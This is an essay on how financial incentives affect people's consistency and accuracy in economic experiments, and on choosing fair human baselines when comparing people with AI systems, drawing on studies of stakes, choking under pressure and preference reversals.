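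Hertwig and Ortmann recommended running experiments both with and without payment. In *Money, lies, and replicability* (2001), their response to the commentaries, they argued that researchers should choose methods based on evidence of their effects, not assumptions. Kühberger called the recommendation a waste of money, since a researcher who has collected real choices doesn't need hypothetical ones. That is true of a single study, but later researchers can use the comparison to decide whether they can safely skip the payments.

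### Gneezy's critique

Uri Gneezy, who also worked on the Nairobi study of very large bonuses, thinks economists have become too attached to paying participants. Gneezy (2026) points out in *Experimental methods* that the journal *Experimental Economics* still considers only papers that use incentives. He wants payment to remain standard, but with more exceptions.

He first objects that payment can make people perform worse. In an experiment he ran with Aldo Rustichini, people who received a small payment for answering IQ questions did worse than people who received nothing for their answers. Small sums may suggest that a task is unimportant, or reduce people's existing interest in it. Very large sums can make people choke under pressure, as they do in sport.

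Gneezy's point about complexity is more relevant to consistency. Real payments need rules that participants can understand, and some methods for rewarding honest reports of beliefs are so complicated that they produce the errors they are meant to prevent. In one experiment, researchers told participants the true probability of an event and then asked them to report it. When participants also received detailed information about how their answers would affect their pay, the error rate rose to over 40%, and only 15% of them reported truthfully throughout. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details. This is a strong argument against explaining complicated payment rules, but not against paying, since paying for one randomly chosen round is much easier to understand.

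Gneezy also argues that payment is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. If a researcher only wants to know whether people give more when they care about fairness, hypothetical choices may be enough. To find out how much they give, the researcher needs real payments that are large enough. Hypothetical choices are also cheaper, which allows larger and more diverse samples.

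This distinction counts against unpaid baselines in comparisons with AI, because an error in the size of the human score can reverse the conclusion when the human and AI scores are close. Hypothetical choices are safer when the gap between the scores is much larger than any plausible effect of payment.

### How economists reply

Economists can accept much of this and still insist on paying. Participants in the experiment with IQ questions did better when the payment was larger, which is a reason to avoid token payments. In an early textbook, Douglas Davis and Charles Holt called it a "fatal error" not to use meaningful financial rewards.

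Holt and Laury reply to Kahneman and Tversky that people may be unable to imagine how they would behave when a lot is at stake. They gave 93 people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rose from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 but kept them hypothetical, people chose much as they had for small real prizes. When the larger prizes were real, the same people were much more cautious. Nine people who faced real prizes 50 times the original size were more cautious still.

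Participants in the experiment faced the large real prizes after the hypothetical ones, so some of the change may have come from practice. The experiment is still good evidence against the assumption that people know how they would act. It is weaker evidence about consistency, because people can be equally bold in every hypothetical choice.

People also tend to overstate what they will pay when the choice is hypothetical. In one study, 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% did when the offer was real. Gneezy cites a later analysis of 28 studies that found a smaller gap, with a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35. Like inflated selling prices, this exaggeration makes people look inconsistent only if it affects some of their answers more than others.

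Gneezy himself reports more direct evidence on consistency. Eckel, Wilson and Yang found in 2025 that people's risk tolerance was more stable over time when researchers measured it with paid lottery choices than with survey questions. This supports the economists, but the two methods differ in more than payment. A survey might ask people how willing they are to take risks in general, which is vaguer than a choice between two lotteries.

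Camerer and Hogarth proposed a compromise for journals. A referee who wants to reject a study because it didn't pay for performance should have to cite evidence that pay matters in similar tasks. A researcher who doesn't want to pay could cite evidence that pay makes no difference. Where the evidence is mixed, the researcher should run the study both with and without pay. For a consistency baseline, the evidence would have to come from studies that measured consistency itself.

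## Three rules for choosing the human side of a comparison with AI

Before deciding whether to pay people, a researcher has to decide what the human score should represent. That decision can reverse a result. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Meta's language model Llama averaged a CCEI of 0.953 on budget problems involving risk, while people in comparable experiments have averaged between 0.881 and 0.980. Llama was significantly less consistent than the human sample in the study's statistical tests. It would have looked more consistent than the Dutch adults whom Choi and colleagues tested, who averaged 0.881.

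A researcher could choose the human baseline by one of three rules. Under "same conditions", people get the same wording, time and pay as the AI system. Under "best effort", the researcher pays people for their choices and screens out inattentive participants, to avoid mistaking boredom for inability. Under "intended use", the researcher tests the people whose decisions the system would make or advise on.

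### Performance and competence

The same-conditions and best-effort rules both draw on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance is what they actually do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped. Someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they don't speak Mandarin lacks the competence. Firestone (2020) gives both examples in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* and argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected the distinction.

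Psychologists who study infants have long distinguished what babies know from what they do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they knew about gravity. Firestone wants comparisons with machines to be "species-fair" in the same way, so that researchers allow for such obstacles before they treat a difference in behaviour as a difference in ability.

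Firestone was mostly concerned with the failures of machines, but the argument applies equally to people. If a participant contradicts themselves in the last five rounds because they want to go home, their score understates how well they can choose. The distinction is harder to apply to consistency than to grammar, though, because some contradictions are slips and others may come from vague tastes. Better conditions should reduce the slips, but they may not reveal any greater competence in a person whose tastes are vague.

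### Same conditions

Firestone gives the example of some image-recognition systems that confidently classify meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Researchers took this as evidence that the systems process images very differently from people. But the systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could describe the picture however they liked. Zhou and Firestone matched the conditions by asking people to choose from labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish". People's choices then agreed with the systems' labels more often than chance would predict, so part of the original difference came from the range of answers allowed.

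Mismatched conditions can also make people look better than they should in a comparison. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received no guidance. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf say that differences in motivation can also distort a comparison.

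In a consistency test, this rule usually favours hypothetical choices. A model that divides 100 points between two accounts receives nothing afterwards, so people should get a flat fee and read the same text. The rule is appealing because, if everything else really is equal, any gap in the scores must come from the choosers.

Making everything else equal is difficult, however. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people and several language models played a game with matching instructions, but the people played a graphical version in a live competition, while the models played in text. Memory is also hard to match, because a researcher can start a new conversation for each of 25 budgets so that a model has no record of its earlier choices, but can't make a person forget theirs.

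Identical conditions can also affect choosers differently. Firestone notes that psychologists reward rodents with water, alcohol or cocaine, children with stickers, and adults with money. Offering a rat the same dollars as an adult would not give it the same incentive. A budget problem full of decimals may tire a person much more than it hampers a model. If a prompt promises a model money that nobody will pay, the researcher can match that condition only by making the same false promise to people, because actually paying them would change the stakes even if the wording stayed the same.

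### Best effort

Developers work hard to get good results from AI systems, and supporters of best effort want researchers to make a similar effort with people. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, recommend better training and higher pay for this reason. They contrast the human baselines for language tests with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov.

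Declerck and colleagues' main case is SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which the best systems had overtaken people on six. Where pay was known, the human participants earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap on the test that paid $3.60. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by paying another group more.

Worker screening also varied. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), which measured human performance on SuperGLUE's predecessor, gave workers 20 practice questions and required a score of at least 65% to continue. The threshold was low because the researchers only wanted to encourage reasonable effort. *SuperGLUE* (2019) was stricter, admitting only workers who scored at or above the median in practice. Five workers then answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human one. If each worker is right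 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time.

Majority voting would be a poor way to measure consistency. Suppose one person ranks tea above coffee above juice, a second ranks coffee above juice above tea, and a third ranks juice above tea above coffee. Each person is consistent, but by majority vote they choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, which is the circular pattern that a money pump exploits. If researchers screen participants with practice questions that measure consistency, they will raise the human score by selecting consistent people. It is safer to screen on something else, such as whether participants can explain how the payment works.

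Even a high hourly wage doesn't make choices incentivized. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) comes closer to what economists want, because its payment rule rewarded participants most for truthfully reporting how confident they were in their answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 588 participants for reporting confidence below 50% on at least half of the ten questions, but this did not significantly change the pattern of human performance.

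A best-effort comparison can also be unfair. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A best-effort baseline at least measures what real people do, but the comparison is still unfair if people get practice trials and attention checks while the model gets only a bare question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also gives this example. Millière and Rathkopf point out that models can do much better when they generate intermediate reasoning before answering. Researchers comparing abilities therefore have to seek the best effort from both people and models.

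### Intended use

An AI system that managed pension contributions would replace the decisions of actual savers, who may be tired, distracted or confused by the forms. Someone deciding whether to use it may therefore not care how it compares with attentive students in a laboratory. Giving savers practice and bonuses in a study would make them less representative of the people who decide now. But savers have their own money at stake, so a questionnaire with a flat fee may not represent their decisions either.

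A human baseline that looks weak as a measure of best effort can be the right one for judging an AI in its intended use. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, describes a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with physicians' replies on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers and 22% of the physicians' to be good or very good. Physicians presumably write less carefully on a forum than they would for their own patients, so the result is weak evidence about what physicians can do. But it is useful to someone whose alternative to ChatGPT is posting the question on Reddit.

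The rule also requires researchers to say which people they mean. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) object that AI researchers compare models with "humans" as if people everywhere thought alike. They gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as trust, religion and politics. They sampled 1,000 responses to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, while answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest from GPT's. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, answers from more distant nations tended to be less similar to GPT's (a correlation of −0.70 between distance and similarity).

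Atari and colleagues found a similar pattern in how people group things. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because people use shampoo on hair. People in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies are more likely to pair by category. GPT's pairings most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

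These results are about what people value and how they group things, not how consistently they choose. But they are a good reason not to assume that a sample from one rich country represents everyone.

Even for a narrow task, several groups of people could serve as the human side of the comparison. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how people and language models interpret the word "they", which can be singular, plural or generic. Nearly all the people initially available spoke English as a second language, so the researchers added two groups of native speakers, one of self-described linguists and one of non-linguists. A company building a writing assistant might reasonably care about any of these groups.

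When the intended users are professionals, recruiting them can change how much participants are paid as well as who takes part. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) recruited 150 ordinary users through an online platform and paid them $10 each for about 15 minutes. It recruited 23 licensed therapists through mailing lists and personal contacts, because public platforms couldn't reliably verify credentials. Each therapist got only a chance to win a single $100 gift card, worth about $4 on average. If therapists recruited this way made less consistent choices than the public, we couldn't tell whether their profession or their pay was responsible.

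The main drawback of choosing a baseline by intended use is that a general-purpose model has many uses, each with its own baseline. Researchers should also test the AI system as people would use it. Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Wen that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced how often its choices satisfied GARP. If the system will only give advice, the most useful comparison is between people who receive the advice and people who don't.

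### One claim with three meanings

The claim that a model is more consistent than people therefore depends on the rule behind the human baseline.

| Rule | People tested | What "more consistent than people" means |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | People who face the same text, time limit and stakes as the model | The model's choices conflict less often on the same task |
| Best effort | Attentive people with practice and real money at stake | The model's choices conflict less often than those of people who are trying hard |
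| Intended use | People who make these decisions now, in their usual circumstances | Letting the model decide would make these decisions more consistent |

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives the same answer to 85% of repeated questions about lotteries. Unpaid volunteers who read the same prompts repeat 79% of their answers, well-paid and practised volunteers repeat 96%, and the savers whom the model would replace repeat 70%. The claim that the model is more consistent than people is then true under the same-conditions and intended-use rules but false under the best-effort rule.

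Beating people under the best-effort rule doesn't guarantee that an AI will beat them under the other two, even though best effort looks like the hardest test. Bored participants may score highly on consistency by following a crude rule of thumb, and professionals may have checklists and software that laboratory volunteers lack.

Readers can tell which meaning applies only if researchers describe the human side properly. Declerck and colleagues found that papers often left out the number of participants and their backgrounds. They want researchers to report participants' nationality, languages, expertise and hourly pay, and to publish individual answers. For a consistency baseline, researchers should also report whether any choices had real consequences, since hourly pay doesn't show this.

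AI companies' reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human expert scores for its chemistry and biology tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

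But on one of those tests, which covered virology lab problems, the experts had to identify every correct option while the model had to pick only one. The format can affect scores a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find them all, though the questions also differed slightly between the two versions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report such differences, as well as the resources people could use during the test.

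### Where the rules disagree

The choice of rule matters more if stakes change how consistent people are. If they don't, paid and unpaid baselines will give similar scores, and the same-conditions and best-effort rules will differ mainly because of training and screening. If real money makes people much more consistent, the same model can match the human baseline under one rule and fall short of it under the other.

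If students, online workers, the general public and experts all choose about equally consistently, a researcher interested in an AI system's intended use can recruit whoever is available. Otherwise, even a carefully paid sample of students may be a poor guide to the decisions the system would take over.

It is still unclear whether AI systems respond to anything like stakes. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) found that promising money to 23 language models had no detectable effect on their accuracy in eight tasks, but they didn't measure consistency. If stated stakes don't affect a model's consistency either, supporters of best effort can argue that paying only the people is fair, because a promise of money wouldn't have improved the model's score. Supporters of same conditions would reply that the people still had an incentive that the model lacked. If stated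 stakes do affect a model's consistency, its score depends on what the prompt promises, so researchers have to decide what the prompt should promise, whichever of the three rules they follow.

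## Do higher stakes reduce errors on problems with a right answer?

Errors are easiest to count when a problem has a right answer. Enke and colleagues used such problems in a 2019 experiment on very high pay with 1,236 students from the University of Nairobi. Each student answered four questions, the first two with no bonus. The experimenters picked one of the other two at random and paid a bonus if the answer was right. Depending on the session, the bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), which is typical laboratory pay after adjusting for local prices, or 13,000 shillings ($130), which is more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

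### Four common mistakes

One question was about breast cancer screening. At age 40, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. A woman who has it has an 80% chance of a positive test, and a woman who doesn't has a 9.6% chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have cancer, about 95 also test positive. Only 8 of the 103 positive tests come from women with cancer, so the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 8/103, or about 7.8%. People usually give a much higher figure, and many say 80%. This mistake is called base-rate neglect, because people ignore how rare the disease is.

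The second task was a card puzzle named after the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. A friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and the student has to turn over only the cards that could disprove the claim. These are the 8 and the brown card, because only an even number paired with brown would disprove it. A common mistake is to turn over the green card, which can't disprove the claim whatever is on its other side.

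The third task came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

The last task tested anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Students used their phone number and year of birth to generate a number close to either 20 or 80. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated the time.

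Enke and colleagues also wrote more intuitive versions of the first two tasks, making six tasks in all. The new screening question gave numbers of women instead of percentages, with a diagram. The card puzzle became a question about which customers in a bar to check for underage drinking.

### More time, but few extra right answers

Students took about as long over each question with ordinary pay as with none. With very high pay they took 39% longer, or about 72 extra seconds per question. The increase ranged from 24% for anchoring to 52% for the intuitive base-rate problems. Enke and colleagues treat response time as a measure of effort, but it is an imperfect one, since people can concentrate harder without taking longer, or spend the extra time worrying about the money. Like the length of an AI system's reasoning, it also doesn't measure the quality of the thinking. Still, the increase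 is good evidence that the students believed the large bonus was real and cared about it.

The extra time barely improved their accuracy. The table shows the share of right answers with ordinary pay and the changes from that share in percentage points. The last column gives the largest gain from very high pay within the 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Right with ordinary pay | Change with no pay | Change with very high pay | Largest plausible gain |
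|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | −3.9 | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 0.0 | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | −0.3 | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −6.7 | −4.8 | 3 |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | −5.8 | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the improvement in cognitive reflection, about 0.20 standard deviations, was statistically significant. Very high pay didn't reduce anchoring either. At every level of pay, students with an anchor of 80 gave estimates about 30 higher than students with an anchor of 20. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%, depending on the task.

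Five of the six tasks showed no significant change, but higher stakes may still have reduced errors in them. The data rule out all but small gains on the abstract problems, but not on the intuitive ones, where Enke and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be as large as in cognitive reflection.

The wording of a problem mattered much more than the pay. Across all levels of pay, students got 14% of the abstract card puzzles right and 57% of the bar puzzles, although both have the same logic. Researchers comparing people's accuracy with an AI system's should therefore worry more about giving both the same wording than about how much to pay people.

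### Why the students didn't do better

Enke and colleagues argue that most of these problems require looking at them the right way, which people can't easily do just by trying harder. The bat-and-ball question is an exception because anyone who checks the obvious answer can see that it's wrong: a ball at 10 and a bat at 110 would cost 120, not 110. A student who answers 80% to the screening question has no similarly easy way to see the mistake. This fits Camerer and Hogarth's view that pay can quickly increase effort but not knowledge.

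Enke and colleagues also found that, among students with the same pay, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. This is weak evidence on its own, because people tend to spend longer on problems they find hard, which could hide a benefit of effort. The comparison between the two bonuses avoids this problem and also shows little benefit.

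Overconfidence may be part of the reason. Students got most of the cognitive reflection questions wrong, but their average confidence on them was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. In Smith and Walker's effort model, someone who is already sure of an answer has little reason to keep thinking, whatever the bonus. But overconfidence doesn't explain why students took so much longer when the bonus was large.

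### What economists had expected

Before publishing, Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students familiar with experimental economics to predict the results. They showed the forecasters how the Nairobi students had done without a bonus and offered $100 for the most accurate set of predictions. On average, the forecasters expected ordinary pay to improve performance by about 25% and very high pay to improve it by another 25%. If 20% of unpaid answers to a task were right, that would mean 25% with ordinary pay and about 31% with very high pay.

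The forecasters correctly predicted that the mistakes wouldn't disappear, but 56% of their individual predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high. Their average forecasts for very high pay were clearly too high only for the two abstract problems. They also expected ordinary pay to make students spend about 25% longer on each question, but it made almost no difference. So experienced researchers' intuitions about the effect of pay are a poor reason to dismiss an unpaid baseline.

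### Weaknesses in the design

The comparison between paid and unpaid answers matters most for human baselines, but it is the weakest part of the experiment. The unpaid questions always came first, and the paid ones then tested for a different mistake. The results would exaggerate the benefit of ordinary pay if students had warmed up by the second half, and understate it if they were tired or bored. When Enke and colleagues combined the five tasks in the table, unpaid answers were right 3.4 percentage points less often than answers with ordinary pay. This difference is small but statistically significant, and it could be due to the pay, the order or both.

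Enke and colleagues say they accepted this problem deliberately. They mainly wanted to compare ordinary with very high pay, and randomizing only those two levels gave them more participants in each group for the same budget. Asking the unpaid questions first also meant that nobody answered them while thinking about a bonus. Enke and colleagues concede that a sceptical reader may trust only the comparison between the two bonuses. This is a reasonable defence of their own conclusion, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether to pay participants.

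Enke and colleagues randomized whole sessions rather than individual students, because the laboratory feared complaints if people in the same room compared bonuses. Their calculations account for each student answering more than one question, but not for similarities between students in the same session. If some sessions attracted stronger students than others, the uncertainty is greater than they report, both about the gain in cognitive reflection and about the gains they rule out. However, the two groups were similar in age, grades and income, and adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results.

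Some students may also have missed or forgotten the size of the bonus. When asked afterwards, about two thirds remembered it exactly. Among all students, very high pay raised accuracy across the five tasks by 3.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When Enke and colleagues kept only the answers for which a student had remembered the bonus correctly, the increase was 5.3 points, which was statistically significant. Students who remember such details may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that very high pay had a small benefit.

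### Evidence from other experiments

Other research also points to a small benefit from pay. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2019), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants and found that pay had no effect on scores. But paid and unpaid studies can differ in other ways, including who took part. Yechiam and Zeif, in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, therefore looked at studies that compared paid and unpaid people directly, with 2,836 participants in total, and found that pay raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average paid participant scored higher than about 58% of the unpaid ones.

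I'd expect published studies to overstate such effects, because journals are more likely to accept experiments that find something.

Cala, Havranek and colleagues corrected for this bias in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, a review of the economics literature. After the correction, pay still had a statistically significant but weak effect on performance in laboratory experiments.

Two older experiments that Enke and colleagues review suggest that pay helps when people have the time or knowledge to use their extra effort. Borghans and colleagues gave people ten problems, including the bat-and-ball question, and varied the pay and the time limit. Pay raised scores on the bat-and-ball question except when people had only 30 seconds. Simmons and colleagues found that paying for accuracy led people to move their estimates further from an anchor only if they were sure which direction to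 move.

### When large stakes do harm

Very large rewards can also make people perform worse. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) tested this with experiments in India and the United States. In the Indian experiment, 87 residents of a rural town played six games of memory, dexterity and puzzle-solving for up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, depending on their group. The largest sum was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month.

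People in the low-pay and middle groups earned 35% and 37% of the maximum available to them, but those in the high-pay group earned only 20%. In one game, players had to fit nine metal pieces into a frame. A quarter of the low-pay group and a third of the middle group solved it within the two minutes needed for the full prize, but nobody in the high-pay group did. The harm was clearer in some games than in others, and a ball-throwing game showed no reliable difference.

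Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who could earn up to $30 or $300 per task. With the larger prize, they did worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10, but better at alternating between two keys as fast as possible. In a third experiment, which used an audience instead of money, students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private and 0.67 in front of the group. Watching participants closely to encourage effort might therefore make them perform worse.

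Psychologists have several explanations for choking under pressure. People may start to think consciously about movements they perform better automatically. Pressure may narrow their attention, which makes it harder to solve puzzles that need an unusual idea. Or thoughts of the money may distract them.

The Nairobi students didn't clearly do worse under high stakes, even though their bonus was also worth about a month's income. One likely reason is that they had plenty of time. Nobody used the full 100 minutes allowed for the session, whereas many of the Indian games depended on speed or a steady hand. The Indian groups had only about 29 people each, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Dividing a budget between two goods is more like the Nairobi tasks, so high pay seems less likely to harm performance on it, provided that the researcher doesn't set a tight time limit.

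### Wrong in the same way every time

All of these experiments measured performance against a target, and most of them measured accuracy. Their results therefore don't carry over directly to consistency.

Pay could make someone who usually ignores base rates more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that without pay they give their usual wrong answer 80% of the time and otherwise slip and enter a different wrong number each time. The chance that two of their answers match is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If pay makes them more careful, so that they give the usual answer 95% of the time, that chance rises to 90%, but their accuracy is still zero.

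Higher pay could also make people less consistent. On the abstract base-rate problems, Enke and colleagues found that students ignored the base rate completely in 38% of answers with ordinary pay and 27% with very high pay. Without pay, the figure was about 33%, which was not significantly different from the 27%. The share of right answers didn't rise with very high pay, so some students seem to have abandoned a simple rule and given other wrong answers instead. If they would have given a different wrong answer each time they tried the same problem, the higher pay made them less consistent. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because no student answered the same question twice.

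## Do real payments make people's choices agree with one another?

Experiments on preference reversals do ask about the same options twice. Participants first choose between two bets and later put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
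- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The safer bet earns an average of $3.95 per play (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1), and the long shot earns $3.94. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the long shot, which exposes them to a money pump. Suppose someone who owns the long shot prices it at $6 and the safer bet at $4. They will swap the long shot for the safer bet, which they prefer, and then sell the safer bet for $4. If they are also willing to buy at their asking price, they will then pay $6 to get the long shot back. They own the same bet as before and have lost $2.

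In the first of three experiments, 173 male students imagined the bets and received the same pay whatever they answered. They chose between safer bets and long shots, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 73% priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare, and 83% never made it. Indifference between the bets is a poor explanation for the reversals, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed.

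Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by proposing that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little for the chance of losing. The students' prices fit this explanation. On average, they priced the long shots $3.56 above what those bets would earn, and the safer bets 7 cents below. When another group named the most they would pay to play each bet, the usual reversal became less common and the opposite one more common.

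### Reversals with real money

In the third experiment, fourteen students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. They chose between the bets in each pair three times and priced each bet three times. Only the final round counted, and before it the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then ran the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 people played with their own money. The players included seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Most used 5-cent chips, so the favourable bets had expected values of 35 to 75 cents each. Players' overall results ranged from a loss of $82.75 to a gain of $83.50.

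The table compares these results with those of Grether and Plott, who paid their participants in 1979, and with pooled figures from studies that closely followed the 1971 design. The last two columns show how often people reversed after choosing each bet.

| Participants | Stakes | Pairs of bets answered | All reversals | After choosing the safer bet | After choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
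| Students, first 1971 experiment | Imaginary | 1,038 | 46% | 83% | 6% |
| Students, third 1971 experiment | Real | 84 | 37% | 56% | 11% |
| Casino players, favourable bets | Own money | 484 | 43% | 81% | 10% |
| Grether and Plott's participants | Real | 262 | 35% | 73% | 13% |
| Pooled studies without payment | Imaginary | 4,644 | 41% | 59% | 21% |
| Pooled studies with payment | Real | 3,185 | 36% | 60% | 20% |

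Real money clearly doesn't eliminate reversals, but it is harder to tell how much it reduces them. The 14 paid students had practice, reminders and an experimenter's full attention, any of which could explain their lower rate of reversals. The casino study had no unpaid group, so Lichtenstein and Slovic could only compare its players with students elsewhere. They concluded that the cause of reversals was cognitive, not motivational.

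The casino study ruled out the suspicion that people in paid experiments overprice long shots because they think it is good bargaining or would rather play than sell. Players also faced unfavourable bets and said how much they would pay to avoid playing them. Overpricing would have worked against a reversal here. But when players had chosen the long shot from an unfavourable pair, they later priced it as the worse of the two 76% of the time.

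The pooled figures are the best evidence on the size of the effect. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed the existing experiments in *Preference Reversals* (2010) and found that payment brought people's choices and prices closer together overall. They report in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (2013) that the drop in the reversal rate itself was only marginally significant (p = 0.089).

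Even that small drop may not be a gain in consistency. People who chose the safer bet reversed about 60% of the time with or without payment, and people who chose the long shot reversed about 20% of the time. The overall rate fell because paid participants chose the safer bet less often (41%, compared with 52%), and that choice usually leads to a reversal. If they had chosen it as often as unpaid participants, their reversal rate would have been almost 41% too. The pooled studies used different bets and different people, so payment may not even be why the choices differed.

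### Could random errors explain reversals?

A reversal may come from a mistake in either choosing or pricing rather than from contradictory preferences. Berg and colleagues test this with a model that Lichtenstein and Slovic introduced. It assumes that people have a stable preference between the two bets, but pick the bet they like less at some fixed rate and price it higher at another fixed rate.

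Errors of this kind can produce lopsided results like those in the table. For Grether and Plott's participants, the model fits best if 12% of answers come from people who prefer the safer bet, with an error rate of 32% in choosing and 8% in pricing. Out of 100 answers, 88 come from people who prefer the long shot. These people choose the safer bet by mistake about 28 times, but correctly price the long shot higher in about 26 of those cases. The other 12 answers add about eight choices of the safer bet and less than one reversal. In total, people choose the safer bet about 36 times and reverse in about 26 of them, or 73%, as in the table.

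The model can fail, however. Let *a* be the share of answers in which a person both chooses the safer bet and prices it higher, and *d* the share in which they favour the long shot both times. Let *b* be the share of usual reversals, and *c* the share of opposite ones. If *q* is the share of people who prefer the safer bet, the model implies that

*q*(1 − *q*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*))

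For the 173 students who imagined their bets, the right-hand side is 0.29. Since *q*(1 − *q*) cannot exceed 0.25, no value of *q* satisfies the equation. Berg and colleagues also reject the model for the pooled unpaid studies, but it fits the pooled paid studies exactly.

The same test on Lichtenstein and Slovic's counts for favourable bets gives a mismatch small enough to be due to chance, although they thought no reasonable error rates could explain the casino results. The 14 paid students fit the model less well.

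Berg and colleagues say that the model fits the paid results as well as any model could. That is limited evidence for the model, because it has three adjustable numbers and only three of the four shares can vary freely, since they must add up to one. The model will fit exactly whenever its three numbers fall between 0 and 1. The finding is still useful because it suggests that payment removes a systematic difference between choosing and pricing, although a person who picks the wrong bet a third of the time is still very inconsistent.

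### Seeing the outcome

In paid experiments, participants usually find out whether their bets won. To separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of payment, Berg and colleagues ran new experiments in which they paid participants flat fees. Some participants saw the outcome of each bet and others didn't. The researchers call showing the outcomes "playing out" the bets.

Without outcomes, people favoured the safer bet in 67% of their choices but only 40% of their prices. With outcomes, the figures were 60% and 50%, and the results no longer contradicted the error model. Berg and colleagues suggest that people used the outcomes to keep score, so the bets felt worth something even without money. But individuals contradicted themselves about as often as before, with a reversal rate of 39% instead of 41%. The usual reversals fell from about 34% of answers to 25%, while the opposite ones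 rose from about 7% to 14%, so more of them cancelled out and the averages made people look more consistent. The samples were small, with 134 and 141 pairs of answers.

Berg and colleagues warn that random payment, in which only one randomly chosen stage is played out at the end, may weaken incentives. The Dutch participants in Choi and colleagues' budget experiment learned no results until all 25 rounds were over.

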